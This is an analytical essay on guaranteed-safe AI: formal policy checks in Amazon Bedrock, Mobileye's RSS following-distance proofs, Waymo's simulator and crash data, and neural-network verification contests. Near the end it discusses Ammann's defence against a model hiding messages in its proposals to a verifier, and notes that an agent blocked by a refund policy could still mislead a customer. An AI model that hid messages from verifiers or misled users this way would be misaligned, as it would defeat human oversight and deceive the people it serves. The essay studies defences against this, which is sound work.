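An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the Ryanair rules by hand. In a test of 62 questions, the share of correct answers that the service approved rose from 25% to 45%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test is too small to show that the corrections eliminated wrong approvals. It included only 18 faulty answers, and a service that approved 15% of faulty answers would still have about a one in twenty chance of approving none of them. The team also held back only about a third of the questions while making its corrections.

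Even so, several hours is very little work for a new subject, compared with the millions of pounds' worth of modelling assumed for each new field in the first section. Here a language model did most of the drafting from an existing document. Larger documents would take much longer to check. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about 49 hours.

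Amazon is trying to automate more of this work. In June 2026 it added one tool that revises a policy until it passes the customer's tests and another that rewrites unclear definitions of variables, as AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). These tools should save time, but a policy that passes all the customer's tests can still contain an error in a rule they don't cover.

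Amazon's own researchers provide some of the best evidence about translation errors. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One translation accepts any valid password or key, another requires certificates from both sides, and a third also requires a signed token for payments. A solver can enforce any of them, but the loosest might break the card industry's security rules.

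The usual remedy is to generate many translations and choose the most common one. In 20 cases judged by experts, this produced an unsafe rule five times. Acar and Goldweber instead order the translations from strictest to loosest. At each step, they ask a language model only whether the extra cases allowed by the looser version still satisfy the original sentence. None of the 20 rules they chose this way was unsafe, although they found at least three unsafe choices among 152 further statements. Bedrock's default is stricter than a majority vote because all three models must agree, but they can still share a misunderstanding.

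Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites work on incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged, so a correct verdict doesn't prove that the translation was correct. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can reason formally about a safeguard's behaviour if a language model writes or runs its rules.

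A correct translation may still leave out something important. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service might approve this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service checks whether an answer follows from the document and the stated facts. It has no world model, so it can't tell whether those facts are true or what will happen if someone acts on the answer. It also can't help with the many chatbot questions that no rulebook covers.

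Each check is also much more expensive than one of Zelkova's. It calls three language models and takes five to fifteen seconds on average, and Amazon charges for it even when it finds the answer ambiguous. Cheaper models will lower this cost, but also that of using language models as judges, which compete with the service.

Amazon avoids part of the translation problem when it checks what an AI agent does instead of what it says. An agent that wants to issue a refund has to send a structured request that names the action, the booking and the amount, so a solver or rule engine can check it directly. Amazon chose Cedar to control such requests in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. People still have to write the rules, though *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents draft them and a verifier checks the drafts. A Cedar policy could stop an agent from refunding more than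 $500, however it reached that decision, but the agent could still tell the customer that a larger refund was on its way.

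## Self-driving cars: who pays for models of the world

Amazon can check a chatbot's answer using only a staff handbook, but a self-driving car needs a model of its surroundings, because a safe distance behind a lorry depends on what the lorry may do next. Driving companies have paid for two kinds of model. Mobileye, which sells cameras, chips and software to carmakers, wrote down a few limits on what other drivers may do and proved that a car could avoid causing crashes if other drivers kept to those limits. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has trained a neural network to generate realistic traffic.

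### How far behind should a car stay?

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Mobileye's model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS guarantees that a car will never cause a crash, as long as other road users stay within stated limits. The car can still be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from swerving into it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

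Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates until it does. Then it brakes. A car that brakes steadily at a rate *b* from a speed *v* stops after *v/b* seconds, at an average speed of *v*/2, so it travels *v*²/2*b*. The gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so it is enough to compare their stopping points. The minimum safe gap is

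*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *t* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* is the least braking it will apply, and *B* is the hardest braking the model allows the front car.

Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, published free software for RSS. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* suggests a response time of one second, acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s², and braking limits of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the rear car accelerates to 23.5 metres per second and covers 21.75 metres before it responds, then needs another 69 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least 65.8 metres.

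The proof extends the guarantee to a whole journey by induction. Whenever the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake, and the formula ensures that it can stop in time. Once the gap is safe again, the car may drive freely until the gap next falls below *d*, when the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) confirmed this with a theorem prover designed for machines that combine software with motion. Its proof depends on the rear car always being able to stop short of the point where the front car would.

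Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to keep such proofs easy. A car with ten others around it calculates a limit on its acceleration for each one and applies the strictest. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, and the software would have to consider all the cars together.

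RSS also doesn't require anyone to verify the neural network that drives the car. Intel describes RSS as a monitor that is designed for the worst move the car could make next and intervenes only when the situation becomes unsafe.

### The price of caution

A gap of 65.8 metres puts the rear car 3.3 seconds behind the front one. German drivers commonly leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 36 metres here. Human drivers would probably keep cutting into a gap nearly twice that size, and each time the self-driving car would have to drop back.

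The table shows how the gap changes with the assumptions, and how many 4.5-metre cars could use a lane if they all kept that gap.

| Assumption | Gap at 20 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's suggested values | 65.8 m | 1,020 |
| Front car may brake at up to 12 m/s² | 74.1 m | 920 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 90.8 m | 760 |
| Rear car responds in half a second | 44.6 m | 1,470 |
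| Rear car never accelerates while responding | 45.0 m | 1,450 |
| German rule of thumb | 36.0 m | 1,780 |

Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so its guarantee doesn't cover cars that brake harder than its suggested limit of 8 m/s². Covering them would add eight metres to the following distance and reduce the lane's capacity by about a tenth. At the extreme, a car that allowed for instant stops would have to treat everything ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide which assumptions are reasonable.

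Better engineering can shorten the gap without weakening the proof. Halving the response time shortens it by 21 metres. Assuming that the car won't accelerate shortens it by about as much, but Intel rejects this assumption, partly because a car can gain speed on a slope without a command to accelerate.

### From a formula to a standard

RSS describes another driver with a few numbers, which are much the same in Munich and Phoenix (though they change in ice and rain). The cost of adding a city, *m* in the first section's formula for average cost, *F*/*n* + *m*, is therefore close to zero for this part of the guarantee. Mobileye had a commercial reason to want this. The 2017 paper argues that self-driving cars can't sustain a business unless they can enter a new city at negligible extra cost.

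Perception is the expensive part, since the formula is useless if the car fails to detect a lorry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want no more than one fatal error in a billion hours of driving, and propose using sensing systems that work independently of each other. If two systems each miss an object about once in 32,000 hours, both will miss it in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A company can collect enough data to test the 32,000-hour rate. But the multiplication works only if the failures are independent, and thick fog can impair a camera and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) at the same time.

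Mobileye still uses RSS. At the CES technology fair in 2025, the company presented it as the remedy for planning errors, one of four kinds of error its safety design addresses, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation*. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for cars that need no human supervision under set conditions. According to Elektrobit, carmakers had built about 230 million vehicles with Mobileye's chips by the end of 2025, but the chips were mostly for driver assistance, so the total is weak evidence of demand for a proof. Mobileye also plans to open a robotaxi service in an American city in 2027, in competition with the carmakers it supplies, according to Popa's *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (2026). The service would give Mobileye its own crash figures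 to compare with the proof.

The rest of the industry adopted a weaker version of the idea. In 2022 IEEE, the engineering association, published standard 2846, which lists the minimum assumptions developers must make about how other road users might reasonably behave. The standard does not cover perception errors or guarantee that the whole system is safe, according to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*). It also does not require anyone to use RSS.

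Intel's Jack Weast chaired the group until that year, when a Waymo researcher took over (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) listed eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia but not Intel or Mobileye. The group had just extended the standard to more situations and more kinds of road user. Mobileye's rivals are thus helping to maintain the practice of writing assumptions down, but they don't have to prove anything from them.

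### An elephant in the simulator

Waymo's cars rarely encounter a tornado or a truck facing the wrong way, so its engineers simulate them. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned world model that generates matching camera images and lidar data. An engineer can add snow to the Golden Gate Bridge with a text prompt, move other cars, or replay a real drive to see what would have happened if the robotaxi had driven more assertively. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

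Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general-purpose learned world model from Google DeepMind that turns text prompts into interactive 3D scenes. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from what a company's own cars have recorded. Genie had already learned from an enormous variety of videos, so it could depict an elephant in the road even if no Waymo car had ever recorded one. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data, which ordinary videos don't contain. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also reported that Waymo expected the simulations to help it expand into more markets.

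Alphabet paid for a general-purpose model first, and a driving company then adapted it to a narrow use, which is the reverse of what the niche argument predicts. Solar companies had done something similar when they made cells from chipmakers' rejected wafers. A developer who needs a realistic simulator for a warehouse or hospital robot might do better to adapt a general model than to wait for robotaxi companies to share theirs.

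Waymo has not said what the simulations cost. Long scenes are the hardest to compute and to keep stable, and the company says a more efficient version brings a "dramatic reduction in compute" but gives no figure. A billion simulated miles at 30 miles per hour take about 33 million simulated hours, which would cost $33 million at an assumed $1 of computing per hour, or $330 million at $10. Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles, though probably few of them in the new model so far.

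Waymo's crash figures also don't show whether the simulator has helped. After about 170 million driverless miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer with any injury. At 271 million miles, in June 2026, the figures were 95% and 82%. Cumulative figures change slowly, and serious crashes are too rare for a three-point difference to mean much.

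Walford's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that Waymo took its robotaxis off freeways that same month because some had driven into construction zones, which are a common hazard.

Waymo completed a record 1.53 million or so driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so fares have to cover the cost of those miles before they can pay for simulators.

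### Why realism is not enough for a guarantee

Even if a simulator reproduced every event exactly as often as it occurs in reality, a million simulated trips would still miss a dangerous coincidence that happens once in ten million trips about 90% of the time. Engineers can request rare events, but they have to think of them first, and they can't tell from the resulting scenes how often such events happen on real roads.

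Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a simulator as hard to validate as the driving software itself. A company might find that its simulator agrees almost perfectly with real traffic, and then update the software. If the new version very occasionally does something odd that confuses the people around the car, the simulator may never have had to represent that confusion, so the earlier comparison is no evidence that it can.

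A proof needs what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction. Whenever the real world can move from one situation to another, the model must allow the corresponding move, though it may also allow moves that never happen. In RSS, the front car may brake at any rate up to the limit, at any moment and for any reason. The proof therefore covers a driver who slows for a red light, one who panics at a dog, and one who presses the pedal at random, and nobody has to estimate how likely each one is.

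The guarantee still depends on facts about the world, but these facts are much easier to check. On a test track, engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but not whether a neural network has captured every way people respond to a robot.

In many fields, people's behaviour is harder to bound than a car's braking. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to interpret, so they would assume only that people act within a stated set of behaviours, as RSS does. They would also let one system combine models of different strictness, such as a very strict one for the sensors and a looser one for social behaviour.

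Simulators can still help test a formal model. Strauss and Mitsch derived monitors from their proof that continuously check whether simulated cars behave as the proof assumes. If a realistic simulator produced a front car that braked at 10 m/s², the monitor would flag it, and the engineers could decide whether to raise the model's braking limit.

### How Waymo argues that its cars are safe

The public evidence for robotaxis consists mainly of crash statistics. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles with police records of human crashes in the same cities. Its analysts count crashes regardless of fault, leave out freeways, adjust for the districts where its cars drive most, and raise the human injury figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. On these figures, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the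 same distance, while Waymo had three. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 crashes with any injury, compared with about 180 for Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, did its own study of 2021 to 2024, when Waymo covered about 50 million driverless miles. Robotaxi companies report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read 736 crash reports to decide which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They judged that only 22% qualified. Counting only those, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The injury result is almost identical to Waymo's own. However, Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes overall in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

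The paper behind the announcement, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The following-distance rule is meant to prevent this kind of crash. Other vehicles also ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often.

Both studies measure Waymo against average drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they don't show how it compares with a careful driver. They also provide no evidence about other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute's researchers say reading reports by hand won't be practical once fleets are much larger.

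Waymo uses the statistics as a check after the fact. Before its cars carry passengers, it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof could be part of the evidence, alongside simulations, road tests and reviews of how the company handles faults.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dismissed safety claims based on mileage as "naive at best". They put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and argued that society would expect machines to do a thousand times better. To show that its cars met this standard, a company would need to drive them about 30 billion miles, and it would have to start again whenever it changed the software. Waymo has covered less than 1% of that distance and has changed its software many times.

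That objection applies to a thousandfold improvement in safety, which Waymo doesn't need to claim. Mobileye guessed that the public would demand that much, but so far Waymo's passengers have accepted a car that is considerably safer than the average driver. The evidence that it is this safe is now strong. Waymo's statistics could still become unreliable if conditions changed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that people may drive more aggressively around robotaxis once they are used to them. A sound model would cover this as long as the aggressive drivers stayed within its limits.

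Driving is also unusually well suited to measuring safety statistically. Waymo can learn from millions of short trips, and most accidents on those trips are minor. A grid operator can't wait for hundreds of blackouts to learn whether a new controller causes fewer than the old one. A proof of safety may therefore be worth more to the grid operator, even though robotaxis have attracted far more attention and money.

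### Could a grid or a hospital reuse these models?

A grid operator might be able to use the reasoning behind the following-distance formula, though not the formula itself. If the largest power station on a network fails, the others have to make up the loss before the system becomes unstable. Engineers could put limits on the size of that loss and on how slowly the others respond, then calculate the reserve they need, much as Mobileye calculated a safe gap between cars. But the shortcut of treating each neighbour separately would fail, because the parts of a grid are too closely connected.

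Worst-case assumptions would cause trouble sooner in a hospital scheduler. If it assumed that any patient might deteriorate at any moment, it would have to keep an intensive-care bed free for every patient. Doctors would want a model with probabilities instead, and justifying one takes far more data and argument than justifying a response time and three limits on acceleration and braking. It is hard to know how to start modeling the effects of an AI office assistant, because the person who receives an email can do almost anything with it.

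The learned simulators are of little use in these fields either. Genie 3 mostly models how things look and move. That could help a robot that delivers medicines around a ward, but not a program that decides which patients need them.

Documented reuse has stayed within driving. Intel reports that developers have built RSS into Apollo, an open platform for self-driving software, and CARLA, a research simulator. No one seems to have published a case of a driving model being reused in another industry, and ARIA has funded separate models for grids and supply chains. The closest to an exception is Mobileye's 2026 purchase of Mentee Robotics to work on humanoid robots. A robot that walks among people also has to be able to stop in time, so its designers could plausibly adapt the following-distance rule, but there is no public sign yet that they have.

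## Verifying neural networks: from aircraft collision avoidance to large models

Mobileye's proof covers the distance a car keeps but not the neural network that drives the car. Katz, Barrett and colleagues at Stanford took on the harder task of proving statements about neural networks themselves. In *Reluplex* (2017), they checked prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision.

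The designers of ACAS Xu had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and worried that this was too much memory for certified aircraft hardware. Forty-five small networks could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system advises the one with the lowest score.

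Testers had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but there are infinitely many others between the ones they tried.

### One property of a small network

Katz and colleagues used their solver, Reluplex, to verify a safety property of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The property is that a network never rates "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards you, and both aircraft are flying at more than 1,000 km/h. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in about 11 minutes each. It is a modest requirement for a collision-avoidance system, because at those speeds the two aircraft would meet, or pass one above the other, in less than a second.

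Other properties were slower to check. It took more than five hours to prove that one network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is close and approaching from the left, and five other checks ran out of time. One search found an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the fault was in the specification.

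None of these proofs shows that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Proving that would require a world model of how both aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### Why each unit splits the problem

The hidden units in these networks are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and solvers are very good at linear equations. But when a unit's input could fall on either side, the solver has to consider both cases. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, as many as the possible states of 300 bits of memory in a chip.

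A network with one input *x* and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Katz and colleagues use one as their running example:

*p* = max(0, *x*)
*q* = max(0, −*x*)
*y* = *p* + *q*

Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The crudest method bounds each unit separately. Since *p* and *q* are each at most 1, it gives an upper bound of 2 for *y*, which is too high to prove the requirement. The bound is too high because it includes the case where both units are at their maximum together, which can't happen.

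Splitting on the first unit proves that the requirement holds. If *x* is positive or zero, then *p* = *x* and *q* = 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, then *p* = 0 and *q* = −*x*, so *y* is also at most 1. Two cases are enough instead of four because the first unit's state also determines the second's.

Reluplex exploits this on a larger scale. It lets some units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the units. Checking the head-on property took around 1,200 splits per network. General-purpose solvers did far worse. Microsoft's Z3 solved none of eight simple properties when given four hours for each, while Reluplex solved each in at most 93 seconds.

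Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard in the worst case as the satisfiability problems that chip makers solve. A ReLU can represent a clause such as "*a* or *b* or *c*":

1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

A ReLU network can represent each clause of a satisfiability problem as a term that equals 1 if at least one of the clause's three inputs is 1, and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these terms reaches its highest possible output only when every clause holds. So a verification method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on every satisfiability problem, and nobody has found such a method. Chip makers face the same worst case and still verify large designs. The proof gives reason to doubt that any method is always fast, but it leaves open how well a good one does on the networks people care about.

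### Better bounds, faster hardware

A third way to check the small network needs no splitting. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Therefore *p* ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and *q* ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. When we add these bounds, the *x* cancels, so *y* is at most 1.

Today's best tools carry straight-line bounds like these through a network layer by layer, adjust the slopes to tighten them, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

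Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP contest. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 main sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 main sets, totalling 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them. Huan Zhang's team at the University of Illinois leads its development, and by 2024 the team had won four years in a row (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*).

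The contest still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the properties it settled. The organisers now allow six hours for a slightly larger set, or 116 seconds per problem. Better algorithms and newer hardware both contributed to that improvement, but nobody has measured each one's share. We can't calculate a learning rate from the contest results either, because the problems change from year to year. The organisers are considering a fixed set of problems for tracking progress.

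Tools also take much less work to write than they used to. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 92% of the problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The winner's code builds on years of papers by a large group.

The organisers found that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The contest doesn't require a checkable proof when a tool reports that a property holds, so an error may be discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. Tools that use limited precision for speed can also miss violations close to the boundary because of rounding. The organisers hope to require proofs eventually, but most of these results currently lack the proof certificate that the strongest form of guaranteed-safe AI relies on.

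### Who paid, and did aviation buy?

Public money paid for much of this research. Ladner and colleagues list grants from the US Air Force, the National Science Foundation, DARPA and the German Research Foundation. Intel helped fund Reluplex. The companies SafeIntelligence and MathWorks covered the computing costs of the 2026 contest. MathWorks sells MATLAB, which two of the tools need.

Aviation has mostly contributed test problems for verification tools. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, supplied networks that predict how long a component will last, with between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). One property to verify is that small errors in the sensor readings don't change the forecast much. The company said regulators would want high-assurance methods before approving machine learning in critical functions, and it wrote a report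 on the subject with Europe's aviation regulator in 2023.

Aircraft makers have a plausible reason to buy proofs about neural networks, but there is no public sign that they do so on any scale. The ACAS Xu networks that made the field well known were an early prototype. Chip companies also gave university researchers hard problems, but they then bought the finished tools in large numbers.

### How large are the networks?

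The contest's networks range from artificial test cases with as few as 100 parameters to VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million. The larger figure makes the tools look more capable than they are, because VGGNet-16 accounts for only 18 problems, and in each the tool checks only whether one photograph keeps its label when some or all of its pixels change slightly.

Verification time depends on the range of inputs checked as well as the size of the network. Katz and colleagues checked whether an ACAS Xu network gave the same advice throughout a small region around a chosen input. For one input, making the region ten times as wide in every direction increased the time from six seconds to four hours.

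| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is sensible across a range of encounters |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A sentence keeps its label when someone rewords it |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A small picture keeps its label when every pixel changes slightly |
| Power-flow predictor | 4,000–680,000 | A plan for the grid roughly respects its limits when demand shifts |
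| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | A photograph keeps its label when chosen pixels change slightly |

The power-flow problems come closest to the guaranteed grid controller in the first section. A network predicts how to run the power stations for a given demand, and the tools check power balance, line capacity, generator limits and voltage. Each problem includes the power-flow equations, which serve as a simple world model, but covers only small changes around one pattern of demand at a single moment. The researchers who proposed the problems also concede that those changes don't exactly follow the laws of physics.

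Another set tests whether a neural network works as a safety certificate, much like a barrier certificate. The certificate has to hold in every state the system could be in, which makes this test more demanding than most of the others. The systems have two to six variables, while a national grid has thousands, so these results are a very early step towards the trained certificates that Nora Ammann hopes to see for power grids.

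Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained with verification in mind. One labelled 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that tiny changes to the pixels would not change its answer on 66% of the set. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, labelled 57% correctly, with a guarantee against those larger changes on 35%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% correctly. A customer who wants a guarantee would thus pay for the proof and also get a less accurate network.

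### Can anyone prove something about a language model?

Llama 3.3, an older open model, has 70 billion parameters, about five million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The inputs may be a bigger difficulty than the size. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, each within a known range, whereas a language model takes text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments (tokens), there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. It could do better only if the permitted inputs had some simple structure, such as a grammar.

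The contest's sentence classifier avoids this problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network uses them to put the sentence into one of two classes, for instance whether or not someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. Researchers collect rewordings of a question, draw a box around the resulting points, and use the tools to try to prove that the tiny network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. A rewording that nobody thought of could still fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

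Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues got a proof about large language models by fixing the prompt. Their program, BEAVER (2025), explores the answers a model might give, always extending the most likely unfinished one. A separate checker tests whether each complete answer is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.55, the unacceptable ones 0.15, and the unfinished ones 0.30. The chance of an acceptable answer must then be between 0.55 and 0.85, depending on how the unfinished ones turn out.

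BEAVER tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. It classed a prompt as safe if at least 90% of the model's answers, weighted by probability, were acceptable, and as risky otherwise. On prompts designed to elicit toxic language or insecure code, it proved 1,561 of 3,000 model-prompt pairs risky and 432 safe. It couldn't settle the other 1,007.

BEAVER improves on sampling, which settled far fewer cases with more computing, but it is still far from a safety guarantee. The tests cut answers off at 32 tokens, perhaps 25 words, and a prompt labelled "safe" could still produce a bad answer one time in ten. The grid specification in the first section allowed one harm in ten thousand. To meet that limit, BEAVER would have to leave less than 0.01% of the probability unexplored. In the toxicity tests it left between 20% and 40% on average.

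BEAVER's cost per prompt is too low to be the obstacle. It processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two for the largest model), or about 0.4 cents a prompt at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. But the search grows very quickly as answers get longer. A company that runs its own chatbot also has an easier option: it can apply the same checker only to the answer it is about to send. Wadhwa and colleagues focus mainly on models that anyone can download, where users can remove such a filter.

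Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for a model's harmful answers to a prompt and add up their probabilities. The total is a proven minimum for the risk, so it can show that the model is unsafe on that prompt but never that it is safe. By their formula for the standard statistical alternative, a tester would need about 53,000 answers to the same prompt, none of them harmful, to conclude with 99% confidence that the risk is below one in ten thousand.

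Other researchers try to prove statements about what happens inside a model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reviews proofs about toy models that pick the largest of several numbers or do modular arithmetic. A good explanation of how the model works makes such a proof shorter, but people have had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main barrier to extending them to larger models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove which parts of an input a model attends to, for all small changes to that input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check small circuits inside models and does not claim to verify whole language models. The team first looked for circuits in trained models that a solver could handle, and when that failed, they decided to "build the object we can verify".

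### The argument over open-ended tasks

This would not surprise Zac Hatfield-Dodds or Andrew Dickson. Hatfield-Dodds argues that nobody can reason formally about the weights of a large model. In a reply to Ammann's 2025 defence of guaranteed-safe AI, he also complains that its advocates discuss closed, well-understood fields when arguing that it is feasible, but powerful general AI when explaining why it matters. He calls the approach vaporware and says he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet.

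Ammann largely agrees about the weights. She answers that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't try to prove anything about a large model. The model generates a proposal, such as a schedule for the power stations, and the verifier checks it against the world model. The world model may contain neural networks, but only small ones. If so, the tools from VNN-COMP could be useful after all, because a network with a few thousand parameters is about the right size for a component. In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark similarly urges researchers to stop assuming that the powerful networks themselves must be deployed.

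This is a good answer, and it makes most of the difficulties with language models irrelevant, because a proof checker works the same way however many parameters the model that wrote the proof has. Ammann also has a plan for a model that hides messages in its proposals. If the verifier also proves that only one solution meets the requirements, the model can either give that solution or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of information. Many practical problems have more than one good solution, though, and she suggests limiting the amount of choice in those cases.

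The plan still needs a task for which someone can write the world model and the specification. Dickson's example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make a dangerous virus. He thinks predicting whether a virus is dangerous would mean simulating a whole human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replies that a cruder test would do. The machine could refuse to make anything whose proteins might help it enter a human cell. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, but a sound model is allowed to be too cautious. Her reply shows that a narrower question can sometimes replace an open-ended one, though this means turning away legitimate customers. She admits that the full plan is beyond current abilities.

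She has no such replacement for conversation, and concedes that guaranteed-safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots. Yet she also presents it as a way to use AI that may be able to manipulate people. Another commenter, who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically, asked how anyone would write a cautious but accurate model of human psychology. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work such AI would cover if it were used only for tasks with a formal specification, but nobody seems to have given an estimate.

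### Do many narrow products add up to a general one?

Ammann answers the objection that these systems are narrow by arguing that the method for building them is general. A team that has learned to build a world model, a specification and a verifier for the grid can do the same for a supply chain, and many narrow products would together cover a wide range of uses.

VNN-COMP offers some support for this. The same few tools handle aircraft, power flow, malware and photographs, and α,β-CROWN entered every category. But people who knew each subject had to supply the networks and write down what to prove. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos did so for the power-flow problems. Many of the other groups chose the easiest property to state, which is that small changes to the input shouldn't change the answer. Several teams also adjust their tools for each set of problems, which the organisers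 would like to discourage.

In the formula *F*/*n* + *m*, the shared cost *F* includes the tools, and *m*, the cost of entering one more field, includes the specialists' work. To see how much *m* matters, suppose there are a thousand fields. Buyers in the largest would together pay an extra £100 million for guarantees, those in the second £50 million, those in the third £33 million, and so on down to £100,000 in the last. A developer enters a field only if the buyers there would pay enough extra to cover *m*.

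| Cost of entering a field (*m*) | Fields worth entering | Share of the total buyers would pay |
|---|---|---|
| £20 million | 5 | 31% |
| £5 million | 20 | 48% |
| £1 million | 100 | 69% |
| £100,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

On these invented numbers, Ammann's claim looks better than its critics allow. At £5 million per field, twenty products would reach almost half of what buyers would spend. If AI did all the drafting, and auditing each model took one person a year and cost £150,000, about 670 fields would be worth entering.

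The claim has two main weaknesses. The table assumes that every field costs the same to enter, but if nobody can write a specification for the five largest because the work is mostly talking to people, then 31% of the spending is out of reach at any price. The table also counts only buyers who would pay extra for a guarantee. It leaves out customers who are happy with ordinary AI, and guaranteed-safe AI would have to win many of them to become generally competitive.

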